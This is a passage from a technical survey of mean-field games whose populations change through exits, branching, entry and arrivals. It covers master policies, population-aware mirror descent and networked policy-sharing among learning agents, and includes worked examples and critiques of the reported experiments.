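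A follow-up, *N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions* (2019), lets past exits affect the movements and costs of the survivors. In a model of banks, a wave of failures can then hurt the remaining banks even if the mix of survivors is unchanged.

### Players who leave successors

Claisse, Ren and Tan (2019), in *Mean Field Games with Branching*, let the population grow as well as shrink. A player at position x leaves at rate γ(x), and a random number of new players, k(x) on average, take over from the same position. In their simpler model, two equations define the equilibrium:

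∂<sub>t</sub>u + Δu − ½|Du|<sup>2</sup> − γu + f(x, m) = 0,

∂<sub>t</sub>m − Δm − div(m Du) − γ(k − 1)m = 0.

Here u(t, x) is the lowest expected cost that a player at x can achieve from time t on, and m is the distribution divided by the starting number of players. D is the slope with respect to position, and the terms with Δ come from random movement. The players' best response is to move with velocity −Du, and f is the cost of being at x when the population is m. Without the terms that contain γ, these are the equations of an ordinary mean-field game.

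The term −γu acts like a discount rate because players expect to leave and costs after departure do not count. The term γ(k − 1)m adds successors and removes players who leave. If γ and k are the same everywhere, a total mass that starts at 1 becomes e<sup>γ(k−1)t</sup> after time t. With γ = 0.2, the mass after one unit of time is 1.22 if each departing player leaves two successors and 0.82 if each leaves none. If each leaves exactly one, the mass stays at 1, but players still discount future costs at rate γ.

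With constant rates, the players' choices cannot affect total mass, so a change of variables turns the problem into an ordinary mean-field game. If the rates depend on position, where the players go determines how many there will be. The standard argument that the usual monotonicity conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium then no longer works.

Claisse and colleagues give an example in which players start around position 0 and want to end near position 5 and near the average player. A player at position x leaves at rate 0.2 and has 1 + (λ/0.2)x<sup>2</sup> successors on average, so with λ = 0.35 a departure at position 1 leads to 2.75 new players on average. When λ = 0, the number of successors doesn't depend on position, and the average position moves almost steadily towards 5. At λ = 0.35 it moves faster, because players who are further out leave more successors. Larger values push the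 average past the target, and near λ = 0.5 the formulas break down. The other players affect a player's final cost in this example only through their average position, so these effects come from where the new players appear, not from how many there are.

Each player minimises only its own cost and gives no weight to its successors' outcomes. The equations therefore do not describe a cooperative team, and the problem of crediting the robot that unlocks a door for its team does not arise. Claisse and colleagues prove that the mean-field solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium once the starting population is large enough, but they do not say how quickly the error falls as that population grows. They add that the model can easily include newcomers from outside.

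In other models, agents arrive from outside. In *Time Dependent First-Order Mean Field Games with Neumann Boundary Conditions* (2023), people enter through the edge of the area at a prescribed rate. In *Optimal Bubble Riding* (2022), traders join at random times within a known period, and an equilibrium must include a best strategy for each possible entry time.

### Players who choose when to enter or leave

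When players can decide whether to take part, total mass becomes an outcome of the game. *A note on existence and asymptotic behavior of Lagrangian equilibria* (2024) gives the example of bank runs, in which each client chooses when to withdraw money and leave.

*The entry and exit game in the electricity markets* (Aïd, Dumitrescu and Tankov, 2020) models gas plant owners who choose when to close their plants and wind developers who choose when to build their projects. One distribution covers the gas plants still open and another covers the wind projects not yet built, so both lose mass as plants close and projects are built. The market price is the lowest one at which total supply meets demand, up to a cap.

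For example, suppose demand is 60 and wind supplies 20. Gas plants with identical costs and a total capacity of 50 offer nothing at a price of 30 and their full capacity at 50, with supply rising linearly in between. They need to supply 40, or 80% of their capacity, so the price is 46. If a fifth of the plants close, the rest have to run at full capacity and the price rises to 50. The distribution of the remaining plants across states is unchanged, so the price rises only because the mass fell.

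Each owner weighs the future profits from a plant against its resale value, and those profits depend on how many other owners will close theirs. In the limit, owners can foresee the whole price path. Aïd and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that its price path is unique. In an example based on the UK market, subsidies increased wind power but could also raise peak prices, because gas plants left the market. Aïd and colleagues analyse the infinite-population game directly and do not prove that it approximates a market with finitely many plants.

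A later model, *A mean-field game model of electricity market dynamics* (2023), includes several technologies and moves a plant from one class of players to another when its owner decides to build it. *Monotone solutions for mean field games master equations* (2020) studies a simpler market in which a firm's revenue depends only on the number K of firms present, and entry and exit have a cost. Its solution is a function of K, so it gives the value of being in the market for any current number of firms.

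The difference matters when the population changes unexpectedly. In the other models, the equilibrium includes a predicted path of the population, including its total mass, and a typical policy depends on the player's own state and the time. If 500 people arrive unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong but the policy does not change.

### Calculated and learned solutions

Campi and Fischer, and Claisse and colleagues, prove their results but give no learning algorithm, and the only numerical example is in the branching case. In *Linear Programming Fictitious Play algorithm for Mean Field Games with optimal stopping*, Dumitrescu, Leutscher and Tankov (2022) give one algorithm for games in which players choose when to leave and another for games with an absorbing boundary. They knew of no earlier algorithm for games with an absorbing boundary.

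The algorithm starts with a guess at two distributions, one for where the remaining players are at each time and one for when and where players leave. The first distribution can have a total mass below 1. The algorithm then finds the best response by solving a linear program, for which fast solvers exist, and averages this response with all the earlier ones.

Averaging prevents the endless switching that best responses caused at the bridge. For example, suppose staying in a market is profitable while the mass of firms there is below 0.6. If all firms leave in the first round and then respond to the average mass over all previous rounds, the averages after the first five rounds are 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6. Each later round changes the average less.

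Dumitrescu and colleagues prove convergence when the best response is always unique and the rewards satisfy a monotonicity condition. The proof needs a special notion of convergence because the mass can drop suddenly when many players leave at once.

Each linear program requires the equations for the players' movements and rewards, so the algorithm calculates an equilibrium of a known model. PAPO instead learns from simulated play without using those equations, but N stays fixed within each episode, and PAPO must be given the correct N at the start.

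## Population-aware policies and agents that join during execution

A *population-aware policy* takes the current mean field as an input, so agents can act differently as soon as new agents change the distribution. Neither PAPO nor a typical equilibrium policy can respond when many agents join without warning.

### Why the starting distribution matters

Policies in mean-field games usually do not take the mean field as an input, and such policies are called *population-blind*. They are enough if the starting distribution is known and no random event affects the whole population, because time alone then determines the distribution. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026) remark in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* that a policy needs the mean field as an input only if there is *common noise*, meaning random shocks that affect all agents at once.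 An unknown starting distribution acts like such a shock at time zero, and an unannounced arrival acts like one during the game.

Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies*, describe agents that want to spread out along a line. An agent in the middle should go right if the crowd starts on the left, and left if the crowd starts on the right. A policy that doesn't observe the crowd, if trained with the crowd starting on one side, sends this agent the wrong way when the crowd starts on the other.

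A two-room game with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Each agent chooses once whether to stay or move to the other room. Its reward is 1 minus the share of agents then in its room, less 0.1 if it moved. If 80% of agents start on the left, 55% are there at equilibrium, since an agent that starts on the left gets 0.45 whether it stays or moves. Agents on the left should therefore move with probability 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125, and agents on the right should stay.

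If 80% start on the right instead, the same policy raises that share to 86%. An agent in that room earns 0.14 by staying and could earn 0.76 by moving. A population-aware policy avoids this mistake by using μ(x), the share of the crowd in an agent's room. The agent moves with probability 1 − 0.55/μ(x) when μ(x) is above 0.55, and otherwise stays.

| Policy | Exploitability, 80% start on the left | Exploitability, 80% start on the right |
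|---|---|---|
| Blind, trained on the left-heavy start | 0 | 0.55 |
| Blind, trained on both starts | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Population-aware | 0 | 0 |

Under the policy in the second row, agents move with probability 0.36 from either room. Like the compromise p in the one-bit game, this policy is not an equilibrium in either case, because some agents leave the emptier room for no reason.

### Master policies and fictitious play

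Perrin and colleagues introduced the term *master policy* for a population-aware policy that is an equilibrium from any starting distribution. Let π(a | x, μ) be the probability that an agent in state x takes action a when the mean field is μ. If everyone follows π, the distribution changes from one step to the next according to

μ<sub>n+1</sub>(x′) = Σ<sub>x,a</sub> μ<sub>n</sub>(x) π(a | x, μ<sub>n</sub>) P(x′ | x, a, μ<sub>n</sub>).

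The policy π is a master policy if, for every initial distribution μ<sub>0</sub>, it is a best response to the sequence of distributions it generates from μ<sub>0</sub>. The name refers to the *master equation*, whose solution gives an agent's value as a function of the time, its state and the current distribution. According to *A Measure-Consistent Operator Learning Method for Infinite-Dimensional Master Equations* (2026), most conventional numerical methods for mean-field games solve for only one fixed initial distribution.

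Perrin and colleagues prove that a master policy exists if the game has an equilibrium from every initial distribution and the sequence of distributions in that equilibrium is unique. Without uniqueness, two equilibria could pass through the same distribution and then continue differently, and agents could not tell from the current distribution which one to follow. The theorem therefore does not cover Hajek and Livesay's "follow the crowd" game when several equilibria begin from an even split.

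Their algorithm, Master Fictitious Play, repeats three steps for a fixed set of starting distributions:

1. A network learns the best response to the average of the distributions from all earlier rounds. Its inputs are the agent's state and the mean field.
2. A simulation computes the distributions that this response produces from each start.
3. The algorithm adds these distributions to the averages.

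The network trains on every start in every round, because learning one start at a time would tend to make it forget the others (*catastrophic forgetting*). For an idealised version with continuous updates, Perrin and colleagues prove that exploitability, averaged over the training starts, falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. The proof assumes that agents prefer to spread out and that the population does not affect how they move.

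They tested the method on a line of 32 cells and on a 16 × 16 beach, where agents want to be near a bar but away from crowds. On the beach, the learned policy did better than a random policy, policies specialised for other starts, and an identically trained network without the mean-field input. The mean-field input therefore improved performance beyond what training on several starts achieved. On the line, a random policy also did well from random starts. Perrin and colleagues attribute this to the task, where any sufficiently random policy performs well.

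### Summing values instead of averaging policies

Master Online Mirror Descent, from *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoids three practical drawbacks of fictitious play. Fictitious play needs a lot of computation to find a best response in every round, round k changes the average by only about 1/k, and the result is a list of networks instead of one policy.

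In round k, this method only evaluates the current policy. Let Q<sup>k</sup>(n, x, μ, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a at time n, in state x and with mean field μ, and follows the current policy afterwards. The next policy favours actions whose values, summed over all rounds, are high:

π<sup>k</sup>(a | n, x, μ) ∝ exp( (1/τ) Σ<sub>i≤k</sub> Q<sup>i</sup>(n, x, μ, a) ).

A larger τ makes the policy change more slowly. Calculated directly, the sum would require storing and running every past network. The *Munchausen trick*, which comes from single-agent reinforcement learning, makes this unnecessary because the previous policy already contains the sum of the earlier values. Its logarithm, multiplied by τ, equals that sum minus a term that is the same for every action, and such a term does not affect the probabilities. With

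Q̃<sup>k</sup> = Q<sup>k</sup> + τ ln π<sup>k−1</sup>,

the new policy is therefore π<sup>k</sup> ∝ exp(Q̃<sup>k</sup>/τ).

For example, if τ = 1 and two actions have values 1 and 0 in the first round and 0 and 2 in the second, the sums are 1 and 2, which give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. With the trick, the first policy has probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, whose logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31. Adding the second round's values gives −0.31 and 0.69. The difference is again 1, so the probabilities are the same.

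The network learns Q̃ directly. With s<sub>n</sub> standing for the time, state and mean field together, its training target is

T<sub>n</sub> = r<sub>n</sub> + τ ln π<sup>k−1</sup>(a<sub>n</sub> | s<sub>n</sub>) + γ Σ<sub>b</sub> π<sup>k</sup>(b | s<sub>n+1</sub>) [Q̃<sup>k</sup>(s<sub>n+1</sub>, b) − τ ln π<sup>k−1</sup>(b | s<sub>n+1</sub>)].

The bracket removes the logarithm, so only the ordinary value of the next step carries over. An earlier version of the trick for mean-field games used the previous round's policy in this sum. Wu and colleagues use the policy being learned, which they found more stable.

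Each round of training has four steps:

1. From every training start, 500 agents run the previous policy for 30 steps, and the algorithm records the distribution at each step.
2. The algorithm empties the *replay buffer*, a store of recorded transitions.
3. A learning agent acts within the recorded distributions from all the starts. Its transitions go into the buffer, and the network trains on random samples from it.
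4. The trained network defines the new policy.

The random samples mix the starts, which counteracts forgetting. When the buffer was too small, the network lost some of the starts and performed poorly. Because Q̃ already carries the earlier values, the algorithm can empty the buffer between rounds and avoid repeatedly training on old data.

The policy also needs to know the current time step, since moving is less worthwhile when few steps remain. The network receives the step as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its position. Wu and colleagues did not encode it as a single number because the network might then treat values between two steps as meaningful.

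### Performance from unfamiliar starts

The main experiments used five training starts and five different test starts. In the exploration tasks, agents on an 11 × 11 map earn −log(share of agents in their cell) minus a small penalty for moving. The table gives exploitability on the test starts after 200 rounds; lower is better. The last three columns show population-blind methods.

| Task | Master Online Mirror Descent | Master Fictitious Play | Same method without the mean field | Older mirror descent | Ordinary fictitious play |
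|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, one room | 78.2 | 84.76 | 163.42 | 175.91 | 135.32 |
| Exploration, four connected rooms | 60.0 | 72.66 | 159.67 | 166.84 | 146.45 |
| Beach bar | 22.05 | 40.12 | 61.71 | 80.81 | 83.24 |
| Linear-quadratic | 8.20 | 22.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Master Online Mirror Descent had 17% lower exploitability than Master Fictitious Play in the four-rooms task and 45% lower in the beach task. Removing the mean field from its input more than doubled exploitability in the first three tasks, which is the clearest evidence that the input helps.

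These policies are still far from equilibrium. In one room with 121 cells, an agent in an evenly spread crowd earns ln 121 ≈ 4.8 per step, or about 144 over 30 steps. An agent could gain 78 by deviating, which is large compared with 144, although the logarithm exaggerates the gain by making nearly empty cells very attractive. Exploitability was also higher on the test starts than on the training starts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too few training distributions. When they trained on 30 starts, they needed a larger network, and their method still outperformed Master Fictitious Play.

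In the linear-quadratic task, agents are rewarded for being near the average position of the crowd. All three population-blind methods reached zero exploitability, but neither population-aware method did. Wu and colleagues explain that the penalty for moving is small compared with the reward for gathering, so a blind policy can send everyone to one fixed meeting point from any start. They add that their method learns more slowly here because it limits how fast the policy can change. When the best behaviour barely depends on the distribution, including the distribution as an input gives the network more to learn without improving the policy.

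### How far an arrival moves the mean field

Suppose N agents have distribution u and m newcomers with distribution v join them. The new mean field is the weighted average

μ′ = (N u + m v)/(N + m),

and subtracting u gives

μ′ − u = m/(N + m) × (v − u).

When m agents join N residents, the mean field moves by m/(N + m) times the distance between the newcomers' distribution and the residents'. With 500 residents, this factor is 200/700 ≈ 0.29 for 200 newcomers and 2,500/3,000 ≈ 0.83 for 2,500.

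In the two-room game, 500 agents are split evenly between the rooms when newcomers enter the left one. The agents then choose again, and everyone follows the master policy.

| Newcomers, all on the left | Factor | Share on the left after they arrive | Probability of moving right | Agents who move | Share on the left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.55 |
| 2,500 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1,100 | 0.55 |

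Agents following a master policy need to know only the current mean field, not how many newcomers there are or where they came from. After an arrival, the rest of the game can be treated as a new game that starts from the changed mean field with less time left, and a master policy is an equilibrium from any starting mean field.

This argument assumes that rewards depend only on shares of the population, so it does not cover cases where absolute numbers matter, such as a bridge with room for ten cars. Like the error bound for finite populations, it also assumes that the newcomers run the same policy as the other agents.

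When m agents with distribution v leave, the same calculation gives a factor of m/(N − m), so losing agents can move the mean field more than gaining the same number. If 200 of the 500 agents leave, all from the left room, the share there falls from 0.5 to 0.17, whereas 200 arrivals in that room raise it only to 0.64.

### The ad-hoc teaming test

Wu and colleagues tested ad-hoc teaming by adding 200 or 2,500 agents to 500 residents that were spreading out in the exploration task. The newcomers ran the residents' policy. The population still ended up spread evenly over the map when 200 agents joined, but not when 2,500 did.

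The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the newcomers had too little time left to spread out. Crossing an open 11 × 11 map from one corner to the opposite one takes 20 moves, and the game lasts 30 steps. The second is that during training the network never had to deal with a large cluster appearing late in the game, because the population always started in one area and then spread. Wu and colleagues suggest adding arrivals to the training.

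The only evidence is pictures of the distribution, with no exploitability figure and no other method for comparison, so the test cannot show how much the mean-field input helped. A population-blind policy might also have absorbed the small group, given how well a random policy did on the line in the experiments of Perrin and colleagues.

The difference between the two groups may also be partly arithmetic. Suppose the residents end up evenly spread and the newcomers evenly cover only half the map. By the arrival formula, the whole population's distance from an even spread is then 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.14 with 200 newcomers and 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.42 with 2,500, even though both groups of newcomers dispersed equally well.

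An uneven final distribution doesn't prove that the policy failed, because even the equilibrium may leave a cluster when few steps remain and moving is penalized. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by calculating the policy's exploitability over the steps remaining after the new agents arrive. This seems feasible, since Wu and colleagues calculated exact best responses in their experiments with 30 starts. The 2025 version, *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, says in its discussion that the algorithm "successfully handles" ad-hoc teaming, but its appendix reports the same failure with the large group.

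### Shocks that agents can expect

A master policy responds to arrivals only after they change the mean field. A resident who expected 200 people to enter the left room in the next step might leave it beforehand, but the master policy would keep that resident there until they arrived. In the model of Claisse and colleagues, players do anticipate new players. A designer who knows how often groups arrive could similarly include arrivals in training as common noise.

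The 2025 version adds other kinds of common noise. In one task, the bar on the beach may close halfway through the game. The network receives the sequence of shocks so far, with zeros for future steps, so its input keeps a fixed length.

Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) tested shocks that more closely resemble arrivals in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*. In one task, set on a ring-shaped beach, a shock can move everyone in a cell by up to five cells. In another, agents try to gather near one of two night clubs, and shocks move everyone in two neighbouring cells together. To nearby agents, such a group looks like newcomers, although the total number of agents stays the same.

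Lambrecht and Laurière first computed an approximate equilibrium policy, then trained other policies to imitate it, with and without the mean field as an input. The policies with this input did better in all three tasks, though their advantage in reward was less clear in the night clubs. Those without it learned only the average of the equilibrium policy's actions. Training and testing used the same kinds of shock, so the results support including arrivals in training but do not show that a policy can handle an unfamiliar shock. To compute the equilibrium policy in the two larger tasks, Lambrecht and Laurière extended Master Fictitious Play to common noise. They also trained a single network to reproduce the average distributions of the method's list of policies, which removes one of the drawbacks of fictitious play.

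Their theory suggests that policies that react to the population may amplify small imitation errors, because the errors change the distribution of agents and the agents then react to that change. If an imitation differs slightly from an equilibrium policy, their bound on its exploitability contains the factor (1 + L<sub>P</sub> + L<sub>E</sub>)<sup>H</sup>, where H is the number of steps, and L<sub>P</sub> and L<sub>E</sub> measure how strongly the agents' movements and the policy respond to changes in the mean field. If L<sub>P</sub> and L<sub>E</sub> add up to 0.2, the factor is about 240 over 30 steps. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller. A second bound, based on the difference between the state and action distributions that the two policies produce, grows only with H<sup>2</sup>.

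### Estimating the mean field or recomputing the policy

All these policies need the current mean field. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* calls it unrealistic to assume that decentralised agents have this global information. It proposes algorithms that let agents estimate the distribution locally and improve the estimate by communicating. Smaller arrivals require more precise estimates. In the two-room game, 200 newcomers raise the share of agents on the left by 0.14. An estimate of this share from 20 randomly chosen agents has a standard error of 0.11, so an agent relying on it could easily miss the arrival.

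Wibault and colleagues study agents that share a public signal, such as a stock price or a reported infection rate. Their policy has a memory of past signals, which can help agents infer what they cannot observe directly. An agent that joins during execution would affect such a policy only through the signal.

Another option is to recompute the equilibrium after each arrival. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, timed twenty updates of ordinary online mirror descent on a small road network. With 50 drivers, the updates took about 0.08 seconds, while a method that models the drivers individually took 120 seconds. The time for the updates hardly changed with the number of drivers. However, twenty updates may not give an accurate equilibrium, and the paper did not compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

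The roads in this model have fixed capacities, so the number of drivers affects the rewards. Recomputing the policy could therefore also handle arrivals that change the number of drivers but not their distribution, which a master policy cannot detect. Recomputing requires a model of the game, a count of the drivers, and a way to send everyone the new policy.

Hofgard, Cohen and Laurière (2026), in *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games*, replace the recomputation with a trained network. They solve many games with different starting distributions and final costs, then train the network to predict the equilibrium values for new ones. For d states and k cost parameters, their bound on the error for new games falls roughly as n<sup>−1/(d+k+4)</sup>, where n is the number of solved examples. With three states and one parameter, halving the bound takes about 256 times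 as many examples. The method also fixes the length of the game. If an agent joins halfway through, the remaining game is shorter, so the designers would have to add the remaining time as an input.

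## Agents that join while a mean-field population is still learning

In the ad-hoc teaming test, the newcomers ran a policy the residents had already learned, but newcomers can also arrive untrained while the residents are still learning. Benjamin and Abate study this case in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*. Their agents send policies to their neighbours, so a newcomer can copy a policy instead of learning one from scratch.

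### Learning in one continuing run

Most learning methods for mean-field games need a simulator. Master Online Mirror Descent, for example, restarts its agents in every round. Engineers can't restart a fleet of cars already on the road, and they can't observe what an infinite population would do. Benjamin and Abate therefore let N agents learn during a single run that never restarts. Each agent learns only from its own states, actions and rewards, and the rewards depend on where the other agents actually are. The games are *stationary*, meaning the distribution of agents at equilibrium stays constant, so a policy needs only the agent's own state as input.

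They compare three ways to organise the learning:

- A *central learner* is one agent that learns from its own experience. After each update, its new policy replaces everyone else's.
- *Independent learners* each train their own policy and never share it.
- *Networked learners* each train their own policy, then exchange policies with the agents within a certain distance, the *broadcast radius*.

A central learner keeps the whole population on one policy, but learning stops if the central learner fails. Independent learners avoid that weakness, but their policies diverge, which makes each agent's estimates of its action values less accurate.

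### Scoring and copying policies

On an 8 × 8 grid, one iteration of the networked algorithm has five steps:

1. Each agent follows its policy for 500 steps and stores what happened. It then goes through the stored steps 100 times in random order and adjusts its value estimates, Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.
2. For each state, it chooses new action probabilities u that maximise Σ<sub>a</sub> u(a)Q(s, a) − (1/2η)‖u − π(s)‖<sup>2</sup>. The second term limits how far the policy moves from the old one, π(s). With two actions whose values differ by 4 and η = 0.01, the better action's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52.
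3. It follows the new policy for 100 steps and adds up its discounted rewards. The sum is the policy's score, σ.
4. It broadcasts the policy and the score.
5. It adopts one of the policies it has received, or keeps its own. The probability of choosing agent j's policy is proportional to e<sup>σ<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup>, where τ is a temperature. The agent takes over the score too, so a good policy can travel further if there is another round of broadcasts.

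Storing and reusing experience is essential in practice. In experiments without it, none of the three kinds of learner improved noticeably in 400 iterations.

The rule's robustness to newcomers depends on the temperature τ. Suppose 50 residents have policies that score 8, 200 newcomers have policies that score 1, and everyone is in range of everyone else. At τ = 1, an agent adopts a resident's policy with probability 0.996. At τ = 100, the choice is almost random and newcomers outnumber residents four to one, so the probability falls to 0.21 and most residents would replace a good policy with a bad one.

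The experiments start with a very low temperature and multiply it by ten every ten iterations. In a run of 200 iterations, the temperature stays below 1 for about the first 150 and ends at 10,000. This schedule is meant to spread good policies quickly at first and to keep lucky scores from disrupting the population later. It should also make agents that join late much harder to absorb than agents that join early.

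### A bound between the central and independent cases

Benjamin and Abate also bound how far each agent's policy can be from the equilibrium policy on average. The bound is lowest for a central learner, higher for networked learners, and highest for independent learners. All three bounds include the usual sampling error of order 1/√N.

The bounds differ because of the differences between agents' policies. Each exchange of policies tends to leave fewer distinct ones in the population. How quickly this happens depends on the network's *diameter* d, the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. After C rounds of communication, the remaining share of the gap between the independent and the central bound is about

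(1 − 1/d)<sup>C</sup> if C < d, and 0 if C ≥ d.

This share drops to zero at C = d because the highest-scoring policy needs at most d rounds to reach everyone. The table gives the share for d = 5. For comparison, the last column gives the number of distinct policies among six agents in a line, with the best policy at one end and scores falling steadily towards the other.

| Rounds C | Share of the gap that remains | Distinct policies in the line of six |
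|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

The formula assumes that the network is connected and stays the same during the exchange, and that agents always adopt the policy with the highest score they receive. The scores must also be unrelated to how good the policies are, for example random numbers. The theorem therefore covers only the benefit of agreeing on a policy, whether or not that policy is good. If agents adopt policies completely at random, the guarantee is the same as for independent learners.

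The theory also keeps N fixed, so it does not cover arrivals, but it suggests why they cause trouble. The error in an agent's value estimates grows with the average difference between the agents' policies and a reference policy. If 50 residents all use the reference policy and 200 newcomers arrive whose policies differ from it by x, this average jumps from 0 to 0.8x, though copying can reduce it again.

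### From 50 agents to 250

In the population test, 50 agents start learning on an 8 × 8 grid and 200 more join partway through. The experimenters ran ten trials with one round of communication per iteration and broadcast radii from 0.2 to 1.0 times the grid's diagonal. At 1.0, all agents can communicate with each other. Both games reward agents for being together. In *target agreement*, each corner has a target, and an agent at a target earns the share of the population at that target. An agent that is alone or away from the targets is penalised. In *cluster*, agents can gather anywhere, and each earns the logarithm of the share of the population in its cell.

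In target agreement, the networked agents quickly passed their policies to the newcomers, and learning was barely disturbed. With the widest radius, it was not disturbed at all. The central learner took a long time to return to equilibrium, and the independent learners were disturbed most.

The independent learners struggled because 200 agents had to learn from scratch. The central learner's slow recovery is more surprising, because the newcomers receive its policy after the next update. One possible reason is that every agent gets the central learner's policy even if the arrival has made it worse, whereas networked agents can choose among many updates. The comparison also favours the network because the central learner uses only one agent's experience. A server that pooled all the agents' experience would be a stronger competitor, but the experiments did not include one.

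In the cluster game, all the networked populations matched or outperformed the central learner and earned much more than the independent learners. This game is a poor test of how an arrival affects independent learners, because they had learned almost nothing before it happened. Their exploitability was low only because there was no crowd for a deviating agent to join.

The independent learners' return rose after the arrival. Benjamin and Abate attribute this to there being more agents to share a cell with. But the reward depends on the fraction of the population in a cell, and for randomly scattered agents that fraction falls on average as the population grows, because each agent always counts itself. The rise may come from rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If 0 stands for an agent alone in its cell and 1 for the whole population in one cell, scattered agents would earn an average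 of 0.12 per step in a population of 50 and 0.27 in a population of 250, so the return would more than double without any learning.

### When half of all updates fail

In a second test, each learner fails to update its policy with probability one half in every iteration, and keeps the old one when the update fails. With a central learner, the whole population makes no progress in about half the iterations. A networked agent whose own update fails can still adopt a neighbour's updated policy. If it hears from nine others, the chance that all ten updates fail is 1 in 1,024.

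In the cluster task, the networked agents clearly outperformed both the central learner and the independent learners, and the independent learners hardly improved. In the target agreement task, the networked agents outperformed the independent learners at every radius, and for long periods they learned much faster than the central learner.

Failed updates are milder than departures because an agent whose update fails still moves, earns rewards and passes on policies, and the population size does not change.

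### Which changes the tests cover

The tests include arrivals but no departures. If the central learner left, learning would stop until another agent took over. A network has no such critical member, but it can become too sparse. With 250 agents on a 16 × 16 grid, or about one per cell, only the networked agents with the two widest radii beat the independent learners in target agreement, and the others did about as well as the independent learners. Losing most of the agents on a small grid would thin out the network in a similar way. In other runs with a constant population, the networked agents generally did equally well at every size tested from 50 to 500.

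Both games also reward agents for behaving alike, which makes copying a good strategy. Benjamin and Abate chose such games partly because these games give self-interested agents a reason to share their policies. By contrast, in the one-bit game, which a team wins if exactly one agent picks 1, copying an agent that always picks 1 would make the team lose every round.

The tasks are small, and the population affects only the rewards, not how agents move. An agent with a poor policy can also earn a high score if it happens to stand in a crowd, since with γ = 0.9 the first 20 steps carry 88% of the weight.

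Faulty or hostile agents could also broadcast false information. Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 10 at this discount factor, so agents could reject any score above 10. But while the temperature is low, almost every agent in range would probably still adopt the policy of an agent that always reported 9.9. Benjamin and Abate did not analyse how much false information it would take to disrupt an equilibrium.

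### Neural networks and estimated mean fields

The first algorithm stores a table with a separate value for every state and action, which limits it to small grids. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* replaces the table with a neural network for each agent, trained with the Munchausen trick described earlier. Agents broadcast their network weights and a score for their policy. With 500 agents on a 100 × 100 grid, the networked populations learned in well under 100 iterations and earned much higher returns than the central and independent learners on both the cluster and target agreement tasks.

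The paper also gives a reason why a network can beat a central learner. Training on random samples produces updates of uneven quality, and agents in a network can adopt the best one. If five agents' updates score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, a central learner chosen at random from the five scores 5 on average, while agents that all adopt the best update score 8. The proof assumes that the scores rank the policies correctly and that the whole population ends up with one policy, so the advantage is not guaranteed in practice.

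Neural networks can also take the mean field as an input. Each agent estimates it by counting the agents in the cells it can see, exchanging counts with its neighbours, and spreading the uncounted agents evenly over the remaining cells. In two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid, pushing an object to the edge and escaping a shark, agents using these estimates did almost as well as agents given the true distribution.

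Each agent must know the population size, N, to calculate how many agents it has not counted. If an agent still assumed that N was 50 after 200 more agents had arrived, and it counted 60, it would calculate that −10 agents were uncounted and that the cells it had counted held 120% of the population. Agents would therefore need an up-to-date value of N to use this method while others are joining. The paper's experiments kept the population constant.

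### Cooperative populations

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) adapts the method to populations that aim to maximise their average reward. An agent estimates this average from its own reward and those its neighbours report. Unlike the mean-field estimate, this estimate doesn't need N, so agents could continue calculating it the same way after an arrival. Agents still score a policy by their own return, because the average return would hardly distinguish one policy from another.

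The experiments used 500 agents on a 20 × 20 grid in six games, with five trials each. The cluster and target agreement games reward agents for gathering, while the other four reward them for spreading out, for example over several targets or around a ring. With one round of communication, networked agents earned more than independent learners in all six games at every radius. They also beat the central learner in all four spreading games. In the two gathering games, the central learner did better than the networks with smaller radii.

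In the spreading games, smaller radii usually gave better results. Copying replaces poor policies with better ones, but it also makes the agents more alike, and a wide radius makes them too alike. With ten rounds of communication instead of one, networks with small radii caught up in the gathering games but did slightly worse when they had to cover several targets. Exchanging policies quickly helps newcomers most when all agents should do the same thing, so the radius that helps newcomers most in target agreement may be a poor choice in the spreading games.

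When each communication link failed with probability 90%, the networked agents' results changed little in most games. In ring formation, agents with some communication radii did better, probably because their policies stayed more diverse, but those with the smallest radius did worse because they were almost independent. The central learner's links could also fail, and it learned more slowly even in cluster, its best game.

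Scoring policies by individual return can conflict with the shared goal. In the earlier example of two robots in a locked room, the robot that uses the last of its battery to open the door gets no return itself, so its policy would score low and its neighbours would be unlikely to copy it. The paper's theorems exclude this case by assuming that an agent's return depends only on how good its policy is and how many others share it. The six games don't require such a sacrifice, and the experiments don't add or remove agents.
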